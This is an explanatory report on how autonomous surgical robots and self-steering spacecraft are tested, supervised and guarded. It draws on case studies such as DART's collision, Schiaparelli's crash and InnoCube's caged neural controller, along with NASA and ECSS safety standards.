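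Correcting mistakes is important because errors accumulate over a long procedure. If each of the 17 steps had a 99% chance of success and the robot could not recover from any mistake, it would complete all 17 in only 84% of operations. The researchers argue that because no learning system is perfect, building one that recovers from small, non-critical mistakes is better than trying to eliminate every error.

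That approach works for a missed grasp, which the camera can see and the robot can repeat, but not for a cut through the wrong duct. SRT-H also starts only after the duct and artery have been exposed, so it does not perform the dissection on which the critical view of safety depends. In a test with red dye in place of blood, the robot still performed well despite the change of colour, although its training had not included the dye. However, the dye did not flow from a cut vessel, and the robot did not have to stop it.

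### Four rabbits and a live electrode

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, tested a learned policy on living animals. They attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. A policy trained on these recordings then controlled two robot arms operating on four other rabbits, all on one day. It also controlled the electrosurgical current, which they believe no learned policy had done in a living animal before.

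The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and could take it back at any time. The surgeon also pressed a key to indicate the current phase of the operation to the policy. Software was supposed to identify the phase from the video, but its output matched the surgeon's judgment only 24.6% of the time. The policy completed three appendectomies, controlling the arms for 15 to 34 seconds in each.

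Two of the six demands have good measurements. The pivot error peaked at 0.20, 0.21 and 0.84 mm in the three rabbits, and the system would have aborted at 5 mm. The only errors above 5 mm that day occurred while a person was steering the arms. For energy, the system had five gates, all of which had to be open before current could flow:

1. The policy's request for current exceeded a set strength.
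2. It made the request twice in a row.
3. The jaws of the cutting instrument were closed.
4. The system was armed.
5. The operator's own interlock allowed it.

Current flowed for 10.8 seconds in total, and the jaws were closed in every sample. The gates could not detect whether the jaws had closed on the right tissue, so the system relied on the policy and the supervising surgeon for that.

In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed control of the robot's left arm to the policy while its joints were in an awkward position. A joint-limit monitor stopped the arm before it moved, and the surgeon finished by hand. This is a simple example of runtime assurance, in which a checked monitor overrides a complex controller. Stopping was safe here because the policy had not yet touched any tissue. All four rabbits were alive a week later with no visible abnormality.

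The way the researchers chose their policy may matter more than the three successes. They compared 31 designs in a simulator, including versions of a vision network that differed in how many layers training could change. As training changed more layers, the error on recordings held back from training fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs in which the pivot error exceeded 10 mm rose from 6% to 69%. A change control plan that accepted updates based on lower error on held-back recordings could therefore allow a more dangerous robot.

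The version that was safest in the simulator never closed its jaws on the tissue, so it was not useful. The version the researchers chose exceeded the pivot limit in 3 of 16 simulated runs, but never on a rabbit cadaver or in the live animals.

### Kidney tumours and four layers of interlocks

Some surgical errors are invisible when they happen. If a surgeon cuts into a kidney tumour and leaves cancer cells behind, the hospital may not find out until the pathology results arrive hours or days later. In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026) therefore decided against a fully learned controller like SRT-H, which relies on seeing an error and correcting it. Axel Krieger, who led the SRT-H team, also co-wrote the paper.

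Their robot uses learning only to estimate the anatomy. A depth camera captures the visible surface of the kidney, and a neural network infers where the tumour lies beneath it. A conventional program then plans a cut about 6 mm from the tumour. After each cut the robot takes a new image and plans again. Four layers of interlocks surround this process:

1. An assistant can switch off the robot's external control, which leaves the arms holding still, and can unplug the electrosurgical tool to stop the current.
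2. The supervisor can shut down the motion program from a computer. The arms then stop within 2 or 8 milliseconds, depending on the model, without waiting for the planner to reach a safe point.
3. The software limits the arms' speed to 2 mm per second while cutting, 5 mm per second near tissue and 60 mm per second in free space.
4. The robot displays every planned cut, and the cutting arm does not move until the supervisor approves it.

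The kidney system's speed limit gives the supervisor about three seconds to react before the tool crosses a 6 mm margin. The supervisor can have less time than that, because the robot's closest distance to the tumour averaged 2.17 mm over the eight tumours it removed, which the tool could cross in about one second. The rabbit system's controller allowed 50 mm per second, at which an instrument would cross 6 mm in 0.12 seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene.

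The robot removed all eight tumours in 77 cuts without cutting into any of them. It operated on hydrogel models made from patients' scans, which do not bleed or breathe. A version that took only one image, at the start, failed in all four attempts. It punctured three tumours, and the supervisor stopped the fourth attempt because the tool came too close. A human surgeon succeeded in all four attempts, taking under 4 minutes on average compared with the robot's 12, and removed less than half as much kidney. But the surgeon's cuts came closer to the tumour, within 0.57 mm on average.

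People did much of the safety work. The supervisor asked for a new plan 20 times in the eight successful operations, about once for every four cuts. Of the four layers, only the speed limit works without someone noticing a problem. Plan approval can also fail because the supervisor judges the plan partly from the network's picture of the anatomy. If the network marks the tumour in the wrong place, a dangerous cut can look safe on the screen.

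### Live animals and people

Robots have done narrower tasks in other live-animal studies. Yee and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a robot running policies trained in simulation held back tissue, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal, without using electrosurgery. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that controlled the camera throughout complete operations in living subjects. The view was consistently better and the workload felt lower than with a human assistant, but the system did no cutting.

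News coverage can make surgical robots seem more advanced than they are. Surgeons controlled the robots throughout the operations described in ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026). Intuitive's announcement about the da Vinci 5 was about permission to sell a feature and was not a study of patients' outcomes. Programmed robots already mill bone and remove prostate tissue in people, but Nordqvist reported in September 2026 that surgeons still controlled operations in hospitals. Researchers need an investigational device exemption to test a robot on American patients for a use the FDA has not authorised. The exemption permits a clinical study before the device goes on sale.

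## What has gone wrong on spacecraft that steer themselves, and what did it cost?

Nobody is beside a spacecraft to take over after a fault, as a surgeon can with a surgical robot. Its own software has to handle the fault until operators on the ground can send new instructions, and some spacecraft cannot receive any. Four missions that depended on their software in this way failed: NASA's DART in 2005, the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli in 2016, and two American servicing craft, Otter and LINK, in 2026. The agencies investigated the older two in detail, but the companies and NASA have said much less about the newer two.

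No one has traced any of the four failures to a learned component. An AI planner stalled in flight during NASA's Remote Agent experiment in 1999, but engineers had written its rules by hand. The failures are still relevant to machines that learn, because a learned controller would depend on the same kinds of sensors, radios and valves. Calculating a failure rate would also require counting the missions that succeeded.

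### DART and a faulty speed reading

NASA launched DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) on 15 April 2005 to show that a spacecraft could find another satellite and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. Its target was MUBLCOM, a working military communications satellite. Because DART was meant to be autonomous, its designers gave it no means of receiving commands. NASA withheld the full investigation report because of export controls, but NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes the chain of events.

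Navigation software keeps a running estimate of a craft's position and speed, and corrects it with each new sensor reading. If DART's estimated and measured positions differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and restarted from the main GPS receiver's readings. That receiver's speed reading was always wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, so each restart put the error back into the estimate, which drifted until the software restarted again. This happened about once every three minutes throughout the mission.

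The receiver's error was a known bug, but the team never installed the fix. Most of them believed the navigation software did not use the receiver's speed reading, unaware that a code change had made it do so at every restart. For the same reason, their test simulator modeled the receiver's speed reading as perfect, so the tests could not reveal the problem.

The design should have tolerated the error anyway. Its requirements allowed for speed errors of up to 2 metres per second, more than three times the actual one. It failed partly because of a setting called the gain, which controls how far each measurement shifts the estimate:

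new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

If the prediction is 10 metres off, a gain of 0.5 removes 5 metres of the error in one step, while a gain of 0.1 removes only 1 metre. The team lowered DART's gain shortly before launch and, under pressure to keep the launch date, did not test the change properly. Investigators used data from the pre-flight tests to show that the original gain would have ended the cycle of restarts.

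The bad estimates made DART fire its thrusters far too often. Operators could see that it was using much more propellant than planned, but they had no way to intervene. The same estimates also made DART miss a checkpoint, an imaginary sphere 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind MUBLCOM. Near the target, a laser sensor first measured only the direction to the satellite, and it would supply the distance as well only after DART flew through the sphere. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. From then on it had an accurate direction to MUBLCOM but no accurate distance, so it steered straight at the satellite.

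DART's collision avoidance system activated 1 minute and 23 seconds before the impact. It didn't help, because it used the same position and speed estimates as the guidance system. When the two craft collided, DART was approaching at 1.5 metres per second, while its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres per second.

DART collided with MUBLCOM less than 11 hours into its 24-hour mission. A few minutes later, DART's software calculated that its propellant was almost gone and began the planned departure. About 30% was left, but the software had also overestimated how fast DART was using it. MUBLCOM restarted itself after the impact and returned to service.

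Scott Croomes, who chaired the investigation, told reporters that "there was not one single cause" and that removing any one of the errors would have prevented the failure, according to SpaceNews (2006). One notable gap in the planning was that the engineers had analysed what would happen if a navigation component stopped working, but not if it kept working and gave wrong readings. The investigators recommended that future craft of this kind have a collision sensor completely independent of the main navigation sensors.

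DART had no learned component. Its software was mainly a timed sequence of fixed commands, a design the contractor carried over from the Pegasus launch rocket. That design works for a rocket, which flies much the same sequence each time, but it could not adapt when the rendezvous departed from the plan.

### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

ESA sent the test lander Schiaparelli to Mars to demonstrate descent and landing before another mission planned for 2020. The lander crashed on 19 October 2016. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) presents the findings of the inquiry that followed.

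The Schiaparelli lander entered the atmosphere as planned, and its parachute opened normally at an altitude of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). As the parachute filled, the lander began to swing and briefly rotated faster than its motion sensor could measure. The sensor set a flag to mark this condition, called saturation, and while the flag was on, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate.

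The lander was swinging back and forth about two and a half times a second, so its movements largely cancelled out, but the software added up a constant turn in one direction. Engineers had expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but the saturation reading lasted a second, according to an ESA statement quoted by SpaceNews. By the end of that second, the calculated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.

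The orientation mattered because the software needed it to work out the altitude. Schiaparelli's radar measured the distance r to the ground along a beam, and the software converted it with the formula

altitude = r × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the beam and straight down. If the lander hangs upright, θ is small, its cosine is close to 1, and the altitude is nearly the same as the distance. At 165 degrees the cosine is −0.97, so a correct radar distance of 4 km becomes an altitude of about −3.9 km. The rest of the descent followed from that negative number.

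| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The software triggers the parachute, and the motion sensor saturates shortly afterwards |
| 14:46:03 | The lander drops its heat shield |
| 14:46:19 | The radar switches on and measures distance correctly |
| 14:46:46 | The software starts to use the radar readings, although they have disagreed with the motion sensor for more than five seconds |
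| 14:46:49 | The lander releases its back shell and parachute, because the calculated altitude is below the limit for doing so |
| 14:46:51 | The braking engines fire |
| 14:46:54 | The engines shut down, about 3.7 km above the ground |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the surface at about 150 metres per second (540 km/h) |

The engines stopped after three seconds because of another rule that depended on altitude. The software calculated the lander's energy from its altitude and vertical speed, and shut the engines down once the result fell below a threshold. The calculated altitude was so far below zero that the energy figure was below the threshold from the start.

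The software detected a mismatch between the radar and the motion sensor, but the designers had assumed that any mismatch would be the radar's fault. They had also reasoned that the lander could not land without its radar, so they made the software use the radar readings anyway after a few seconds. The software had no rule to check its estimate of the lander's orientation, even though the radar could not have received echoes from the ground if the lander had really been upside down.

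Tolker-Nielsen recommends simple checks, such as rejecting an altitude that is below zero or that falls from 3.7 km to a negative value within a second. The inquiry board believed the lander might still have landed after the sensor error if its software had used the radar to work out which way was down.

Before the flight, engineers ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeated the landing many times with randomly varied conditions. Their parachute model left out the pulsing of the canopy at supersonic speed, which alone could have caused the fast rotation. After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran its own, more detailed model, and the rotation exceeded the sensor's limit in many runs. If a simulator cannot produce the dangerous scenarios, any estimate of residual risk based on it will be too low, no matter how many times engineers run it.

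The inquiry calls the overlong flag the fundamental cause of the crash. Nobody recorded the flag's duration when the sensor was delivered or tested the sensor in saturation afterwards. The landing would probably have succeeded with a 15-millisecond flag, and the other weaknesses might never have been found.

The decisions in this chain came from programmed rules, with no learned component. The flight software performed as its specification required. It did contain a sign error, but the error came from an incomplete requirement and turned out to be harmless. Checking the software against its specification would not have saved the lander, because the specification itself was wrong.

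### Otter's silent radio

Otter 24C was a 335 kg craft that Starfish Space, a company in Washington state, built to inspect dead satellites for NASA's SSPICY mission. Its planned autonomy may have been the most ambitious of the four craft. NASA's *What is SSPICY?* describes two onboard programs. One would use cameras and computer vision to work out how a target was positioned and moving, and the other would decide whether to approach or abort. From 2027, Otter was due to come within hundreds of metres of up to four inoperable American objects over about two years.

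Otter never reached any of the retired satellites it was meant to inspect. The fullest account of what happened is 林 (2026), *美國太空總署檢視退役衛星任務受挫 太空船失聯凸顯軌道挑戰*, a Taiwanese news report compiled from foreign coverage. Otter launched on 1 October 2026 and lost contact during commissioning, when operators test and calibrate a craft's systems. Investigators found an error in the fault protection system, which detects anomalies and responds by shutting systems down or adjusting them. The error kept the radio switched off, so operators could not restore contact.

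Starfish announced the loss on 3 November. Boyle (2026), in *Starfish Space loses contact with its Otter spacecraft, ending satellite inspection mission*, quotes the company as saying that it and NASA are looking for ways to meet the mission's aims with other Starfish spacecraft. NASA's *Small Satellite Missions* confirms that the agency and the company have given up on recovering Otter. Wall (2026), in *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft*, reports that Astro Digital, which built the body of the craft, agrees.

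This explains why the silence is permanent, but not why the fault protection turned the radio off. Shutting down a faulty unit is often sensible, but a spacecraft with its radio off does not stay safe for long, because the people who could correct the fault can no longer contact it.

CAPSTONE, an earlier NASA-funded craft, recovered from a similar problem. NASA's *CAPSTONE to Test Technologies After Recovery from Communications Issue* (2023) reports that the craft stopped receiving commands on 26 January 2023 but could still send data. On 6 February, a timer that restarts the craft when it has gone too long without a command rebooted it and restored contact. A timer like this would rescue a craft in Otter's condition only if the restart also turned the radio back on.

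The reported fault did not involve Otter's computer vision software, and the craft went silent months before its first planned inspection. Its loss therefore provides no evidence about whether a spacecraft can safely approach a satellite using vision software. Such software often includes a trained neural network, but NASA does not specify whether Otter's did.

### The attempt to rescue Swift

NASA launched the Neil Gehrels Swift Observatory in 2004 to study gamma-ray bursts. NASA planned two years of observations, but the telescope provided more than twenty. NASA's *Swift Boost Mission* (2026) explains that solar storms then increased atmospheric drag on the telescope, so it sank faster than expected. In September 2025 the agency hired Katalyst Space, an Arizona company, to build LINK, a robotic craft that would lift Swift back up. Katalyst had less than a year to design, build, test and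 launch the craft.

Swift had no fittings for another craft to hold. LINK was going to approach it, look for places where at least one of its three grippers could attach, and then raise it to 600 km over two to three months, according to *No-Go for Katalyst's Reboost of NASA's Swift Observatory* (2026).

LINK launched on 3 July 2026. *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets* (Smith, 2026) reports a talk in which Kieran Wilson, who led the mission at Katalyst, described what went wrong. About a week after launch, a switch failed in the power supply to the reaction wheels, which turn a spacecraft one way by spinning the other way. Engineers changed the software and how they operated the craft to work around the problem. Then a thruster valve stopped responding and LINK began to spin. Another power switch failed "downstream of that", as Wilson put it. He blamed the loss of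 the reaction wheels for most of what followed.

On 28 July Katalyst reported that LINK had been spinning around several axes for 72 hours. By 5 August engineers had slowed the spin from 9 degrees per second (one turn every 40 seconds) to 1.47 degrees per second (about one turn every four minutes). They sent new control software on 11 August, but LINK still could not grip a telescope safely, and on 19 August NASA announced that it would not attempt the capture. The agency still hoped for a close approach, but LINK could not make one.

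Wilson discusses switches, wheels and a valve, and mentions no learned component. His team got some parts of the mission to work, including the robot arms, which deployed as planned, and the electric thrusters. Xinhua's *NASA confirms Swift observatory has re-entered Earth's atmosphere* (2026) reports that LINK burned up on 25 September and that Swift followed on 4 November.

### Counting the losses

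DART cost $110 million, more than double the $47 million the contractor had proposed. Boyle puts the cost of the Otter mission at $15 million, and NASA's contract for LINK was worth $30 million. Aerospace America's *NASA calls off Swift observatory boost attempt citing control issue* values Swift at $500 million. ESA set up the Schiaparelli inquiry to find the causes of the loss and its consequences for the 2020 mission, not to estimate its cost.

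These sums leave out what the missions failed to deliver. DART met none of its 14 objectives for flying close to another satellite, which were the reason for the mission. Schiaparelli sent data throughout its descent, which the inquiry needed to reconstruct the crash in such detail, but the measurements it had stored to transmit after landing were lost.

Swift's loss also affects other observatories, because the telescope could turn quickly towards a short-lived burst and alert them to make their own observations. NASA ended Swift's science mission on 23 October and intends to fill part of the gap with existing missions. The agency told Aerospace America that it had no plans to try again to boost Swift. It had earlier said that a boost would cost less than replacing the telescope's capabilities.

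The cost of a delay is harder to estimate. A hospital can repeat a failed robotic test the next day, but Earth and Mars are well placed for a launch only about every 26 months. When Schiaparelli failed after a seven-month flight, the next landing attempt was four years away. The partners continued planning that mission without the successful rehearsal they had wanted. Otter's inspections must now wait for room on another Starfish mission.

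A dead spacecraft can also endanger others. Satellites in low orbit travel at about 28,000 km/h, so two on crossing paths can destroy each other and scatter fragments. DART and MUBLCOM were on almost the same path and met at walking pace, so both survived. The Jerusalem Post's *Spacecraft crashed into rendezvous satellite* reports that NASA said neither craft threatened other satellites and both would eventually burn up. Otter, a 335 kg spacecraft meant to help deal with debris, is now debris, and its operators cannot steer it away from other spacecraft. Swift weighed 3,200 pounds (about 1,450 kg) and came down over Indonesia. NASA expected some parts to survive the fall but rated the risk to people as low, according to CBS News' *3,200-pound space telescope plunges back to Earth after 22 years in orbit* (2026).

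No one could visit any of the craft to repair it. A technician with a replacement valve or switch might have saved LINK, and someone able to turn Otter's radio back on might have saved that mission. Both craft were meant to help make repair visits routine, so their failures also delay the visits that could fix similar faults.

NASA's defence is that some missions are worth a high risk of failure. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said after the Swift attempt that the agency should "take smart risks when the potential return is worth it". The arithmetic supports him in this case. Suppose a boosted Swift would have produced science worth $250 million, half of what Aerospace America says the observatory is worth. A $30 million attempt would then need a 12% chance of success to break even, and Swift was going to fall anyway.

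The argument is weaker for DART. NASA had accepted it as a cheap, high-risk experiment, but did not strengthen its safeguards when the mission became much more important to the agency. DART also put another spacecraft at risk: MUBLCOM, a working satellite that could not move out of the way.

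## What must a self-steering spacecraft satisfy before it is trusted?

DART's collision avoidance used the same wrong position estimate as its guidance, and Otter's fault protection kept the radio switched off when operators needed it to save the spacecraft. Engineers have to check a spacecraft's safeguards as carefully as the software they guard. The safeguards must also cope with slow communication, radiation and very little computing power, sometimes during manoeuvres that nobody can interrupt.

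### Conditions that shape the design

Mars is about 225 million km from Earth on average, so a radio signal takes 12.5 minutes to arrive. The Schiaparelli lander hit the ground 125 seconds after its software triggered the parachute. At Mars's average distance, news that the parachute had opened would reach Earth about ten minutes after the crash. Craft in low Earth orbit have almost no delay but are often out of range. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators of InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite, could contact it for at most about 12 minutes per pass.

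Radiation interferes with a spacecraft's computer. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics*, a review by Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), distinguishes sudden errors caused by single particles from damage that builds up over a mission. A single particle can flip a bit in memory. A neural network commonly stores each adjustable number in 32 bits, some of which set the number's scale. Flipping the highest of these scale bits changes 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can ruin the network's output. Engineers can add error checks and spare processors, but spares use power and may fail for the same reason as the original.

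Power and heat also limit the computer. Space has no air to carry heat away, so the craft can only conduct it through its structure and radiate it. InnoCube's attitude computer runs at 40 MHz and has 256 kB of working memory, less than a typical phone photo takes up. With a slow computer, the craft acts on old information. If the software takes two seconds to process an image while the craft approaches its target at 10 cm per second, the position estimate will be off by 20 cm unless the software corrects for the delay.

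### Finding a fault and surviving it

Spacecraft handle faults in three steps: detection, isolation and recovery. To detect a fault, software compares a reading with physical limits or with an independent measurement of the same quantity. It then has to isolate the faulty part. If two sensors disagree, the software cannot determine which is wrong. With three, it can reject the one that disagrees with the other two. To recover, it switches to a spare, restarts the unit or changes how the craft operates.

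Engineers prepare for this with a failure modes and effects analysis, in which they work out how each component's possible failures would affect the craft. ECSS, a standards body that brings together ESA, national space agencies and industry, lists failures to consider for a learned component in its *Machine learning handbook* (2024). The component may fail to run, run at the wrong time, give a wrong answer or receive a wrong input, such as the wrong readings that DART's engineers had overlooked.

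A spacecraft is one-fault tolerant if it stays safe after any single failure, and two-fault tolerant if it stays safe after any two. The International Space Station's rules require visiting craft to be two-fault tolerant where the result could be catastrophic, such as a collision.

Spares help most when they fail independently. Suppose each of two altitude sensors has a 1% chance of failing during a landing. If the failures are independent, the lander loses both sensors in 1 in 10,000 landings. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as dust, the rate rises to about 1 in 1,000. ECSS therefore recommends against using one machine-learning component as the backup for another. Two networks trained on similar images may well misread the same shadow.

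### Why safe mode can doom a lander

In safe mode, a spacecraft stops its planned work, turns its solar panels to the Sun and contacts the ground. This works well between planets because the craft can coast without its engine, there is nothing nearby to hit, and engineers may have days to find the fault. The craft still needs power, a tolerable temperature and a working radio.

A lander cannot safely stop its planned work during descent, because it would fall. If its software detects a fault and shuts down the engine 100 metres above the Moon, while the lander is descending at 5 metres per second, it hits the ground about eight seconds later at almost 19 metres per second (67 km/h). Lunar gravity adds 1.6 metres per second to its speed every second, and pointing the solar panels at the Sun would make no difference. Entering orbit around a planet has a similar deadline, because a craft that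 stops its engine burn too early flies past.

During these manoeuvres, the software has to carry on with whatever still works. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this by switching from the learned controller to a simpler, trusted one that can also complete the manoeuvre. The designers have to build and test that second controller before launch, and it needs working sensors. Schiaparelli's software also carried on, but with a badly wrong estimate of the lander's orientation.

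Of the two ways of being wrong, one may also be more serious than the other. ECSS gives the example of a lunar lander that uses machine learning to estimate its height and decide when to fire its engines. It crashes if it fires too late, but if it fires too early it wastes fuel and may still land if it carries enough to spare. The handbook suggests running a conventional height estimate alongside the learned one and comparing them continuously. If they disagree, the software can check whether the current sensor data resemble the training data and, if not, rely on the conventional estimate.

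### Approach paths that miss and zones to stay out of

For a spacecraft approaching a satellite, designers can choose a path on which the craft would drift past the satellite if its engine failed. Such a path is passively safe, because the craft needs no working engine, computer or sensor to avoid a collision.

The simplest example uses a slightly lower orbit. The time a satellite takes to go round the Earth grows with the 3/2 power of the orbit's radius r. If one craft flies a small height h below another, its orbit takes less time by a fraction of about 1.5 × h/r. Each orbit is 2πr long, so the lower craft gains

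2πr × 1.5 × h/r = 3πh

on the upper one every time round. A craft 100 metres below its target therefore gains about 940 metres per orbit. If its engine dies while it is catching up, it passes 100 metres underneath and keeps going.

The craft has to leave that path to dock, and it loses passive safety close to the target. If its thrusters fail when it is 10 metres away and closing at 10 cm per second, it will reach the target in 100 seconds. Orbital motion will have shifted it sideways by only about one metre by then, which is not enough to miss most satellites. For the last stretch, the craft therefore needs a second way to brake or back off that does not depend on whatever has failed.

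A keep-out zone is a region the craft must not enter, or must not enter without permission. The space station has one with a radius of 200 metres, and controllers approve each visiting craft before it goes in. Some zones are ranges of directions, such as a cone around the Sun that a sensitive camera must not point into. Software can enforce these zones only if its estimates of the craft's position and orientation are accurate. Just before DART hit its target, its software calculated that the target was 130 metres away, so a 100-metre keep-out zone based on the same estimate would not have stopped the craft.

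### How NASA ranks missions and software

Under its rule NPR 8705.4, NASA sorts its robotic missions into four risk classes based on factors such as priority, cost, complexity and planned lifetime. NASA accepts the least risk in Class A missions, such as the James Webb Space Telescope, which need the most testing and backup hardware. It accepts the most risk in Class D missions, which lets it try new technology cheaply. The ranking mainly reflects what NASA would lose if the mission failed, so it is a poor guide to the danger a cheap spacecraft poses to an expensive one nearby.

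NPR 7150.2 classifies software on a separate scale from A to F, and its letters do not correspond to those on the other scale. Class A software flies on crewed vehicles and Class B on robotic ones, while the lower classes cover uses such as mission support, research and office computing. Safety-critical software of any class must meet extra requirements. For example, it must start in a known safe state, and no single software event may set off a hazard.

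One of the extra requirements is poorly suited to neural networks. Engineers must test every decision in safety-critical code and show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome by itself. Conventional programs contain many such decisions, such as "if the height is below 100 metres and the radar is working, release the parachute". A neural network does almost the same multiplications and additions for every input, so it can pass this test after a few runs that reveal little about how it will behave.

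Crewed vehicles must also satisfy NASA's human-rating rules in NPR 8705.2. The vehicle must withstand at least one failure without a catastrophe, or more if the safety analysis requires it. It must also tolerate a mistaken command from the crew. The crew must be able to override the automation and steer by hand, except where taking control would itself cause a catastrophe. A learned controller could fly on such a vehicle, but not as the only means of control.

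### Europe's handbook on machine learning

According to the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), neither ESA nor the other space agencies had a finished standard for qualifying AI in 2024, and each project had to define its own. European software rules assumed that a program always follows its written logic. The ECSS handbook offers guidance for machine-learning components in all but the most critical software.

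How critical software is depends on the worst result its failure could cause and on whether hardware, other software or an operating procedure can prevent that result.

| Worst result of a failure | Category with no backup | Category with an adequate backup |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as a death | A | B |
| Critical, such as the loss of the mission | B | C |
| Major damage to the mission's results | C | D |
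| Minor | D | Not defined |

The handbook excludes category A, so it doesn't cover a learned controller whose failure could kill someone unless the craft has a backup, which moves the controller to category B. If the backup is software, it becomes category A itself, so in practice it has to be conventional software. This moves the heaviest burden of proof from the network to a smaller program that engineers already know how to check.

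ECSS recommends a "safety cage" as the backup. Engineers define the catastrophic states and a band of warning states around them. When the craft enters the warning band, a monitor either blocks the next action or forces a different one. The cage must be loose enough for the learned component to do useful work, but tight enough to stop dangerous commands.

The handbook is advice, so a project can follow it selectively. ECSS (2025) published a revised general software standard in April 2025. Its list of standards from that November includes one for machine learning, marked as in production or planned (ECSS, 2025). ESA has also run a research project to extend the handbook, with vision-based navigation as one of its test cases.

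### Astrobee: a network proposes and a solver checks

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, 30 cm wide, that flies inside the space station. Its computer has to plan a path that obeys the laws of motion, stays within limits on speed and thrust, and keeps a minimum distance from obstacles. A program called a solver starts from a rough path, usually a straight line, and improves it step by step until the path meets all the constraints.

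Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025), in *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, trained a neural network on about 13,000 solved problems to propose a better starting path for the solver, which still produced the final path. They tested the system on the station on 13 February 2025 with 18 trajectories, planning each once from a straight line and once from the network's proposal.

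| Type of path | Planning time from a straight line | Planning time from the network's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation or obstacles | 8.3 s | 8.9 s |
| With rotation | 2.6 s | 1.1 s |
| Obstacles like those in training | 14.3 s | 7.0 s |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 11.2 s | 12.7 s |

When obstacles were unfamiliar, most of the network's proposed paths were unusable, and some went straight through the obstacle. The solver repaired them, so a bad proposal delayed the robot but did not make it fly a bad path. This works well for a robot that can hover while the solver works, but a lander might not have the extra second and a half.

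Stanford University's *AI advances robot navigation on the International Space Station* (2025) describes further precautions. The obstacles existed only in software, a second Astrobee stood by, and operators could abort a run. The solver also cannot catch errors in Astrobee's estimate of its own position, which drifted in parts of the module with few visual landmarks. A path that is safe on the computer's map can then lead into a wall. The researchers therefore chose areas with more landmarks and let operators take over if the robot lost track of its position.

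### InnoCube: a learned controller in a cage

The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) announced that a neural network had turned the InnoCube satellite to a chosen orientation on 30 October 2025. Once a second, the network read the satellite's orientation, rotation and wheel speeds and directly set the torque on three reaction wheels. It had learned by trial and error entirely in simulation, and its file was only about 105 kB.

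The team built a safety cage around the network along the lines of the ECSS handbook. It limited two wheels to 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm) and the third to 700, although they can physically spin at 16,400. The limit matters because a wheel can only give the satellite as much rotation as it stores:

satellite's turn rate = wheel inertia × wheel speed ÷ satellite inertia

By Djebko and colleagues' figures, a wheel at 1,500 rpm can turn a resting satellite at about 12 degrees per second. The third wheel could turn it at about 24 degrees per second even at 700 rpm, because it acts about the satellite's long axis, where inertia is much lower. A separate monitor guarded against such fast rotation by shutting down the controller if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis. Each experiment also ended after 15 minutes.

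After a shutdown, InnoCube sent no more commands to its wheels and was free to tumble. That was a safe state for this satellite because it has solar panels on all four long sides and generates power even while tumbling. A satellite that must keep one panel facing the Sun would need a different response.

Conditions in orbit differed from the simulator in ways the team had not modelled. The wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after they were switched on, and one speed reading jumped by about 185 rpm although the satellite's orientation did not change. On 17 December the controller still completed seven manoeuvres in a row, ending within one degree of the target each time. It took 44 to 96 seconds per manoeuvre, compared with 14 to 38 in simulation. InnoCube's conventional controller reached the same accuracy in only three of seven, but its engineers had tuned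 it for a mission that needed far less precision. The accuracy figures come from the satellite's own gyroscope, so they exclude any gyroscope error.

The university's conclusion that AI can work reliably in safety-critical space missions goes further than the flights support, because a failed manoeuvre would have left a small satellite tumbling harmlessly until the next pass.

### Perseverance: a route planned on Earth

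On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres on Mars along routes that an AI model had planned. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that the model, Anthropic's Claude, analysed images from orbit and data on ground slope to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and chose the waypoints that human planners normally set.

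The AI worked on Earth, so engineers could check its plan before the rover moved. They ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 variables. According to JPL, the check was meant to ensure that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Compatibility alone does not prove that the route was safe. The rover also evaluated possible paths itself as it drove, which added further protection.

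The signal delay meant that nobody on Earth could have steered the rover past a rock in time. But the rover averaged less than two metres per minute on its two-and-a-half-hour second drive, and a rover on firm, level ground can usually stop and wait for help. Two successful drives show that the method can work but are far too few to estimate how often it would fail.

### Testing in stages

Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap" in which operators do not trust autonomous software enough to let it fly, but need to see it fly before they can trust it. The researchers propose closing this gap with a series of tests in which real parts of the spacecraft replace simulated ones.

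The tests have to be closed-loop, meaning the software's actions change what it senses next. Older spacecraft tests often feed the software recorded data and check that it runs. Such tests can't show whether a small error leads to a larger one later, as DART's did.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Poor designs and rare combinations of conditions, over thousands of runs | Effects that the textbook equations leave out |
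| Detailed simulation | Motors at their limits and unexpected interactions between subsystems | Timing on the real flight computer |
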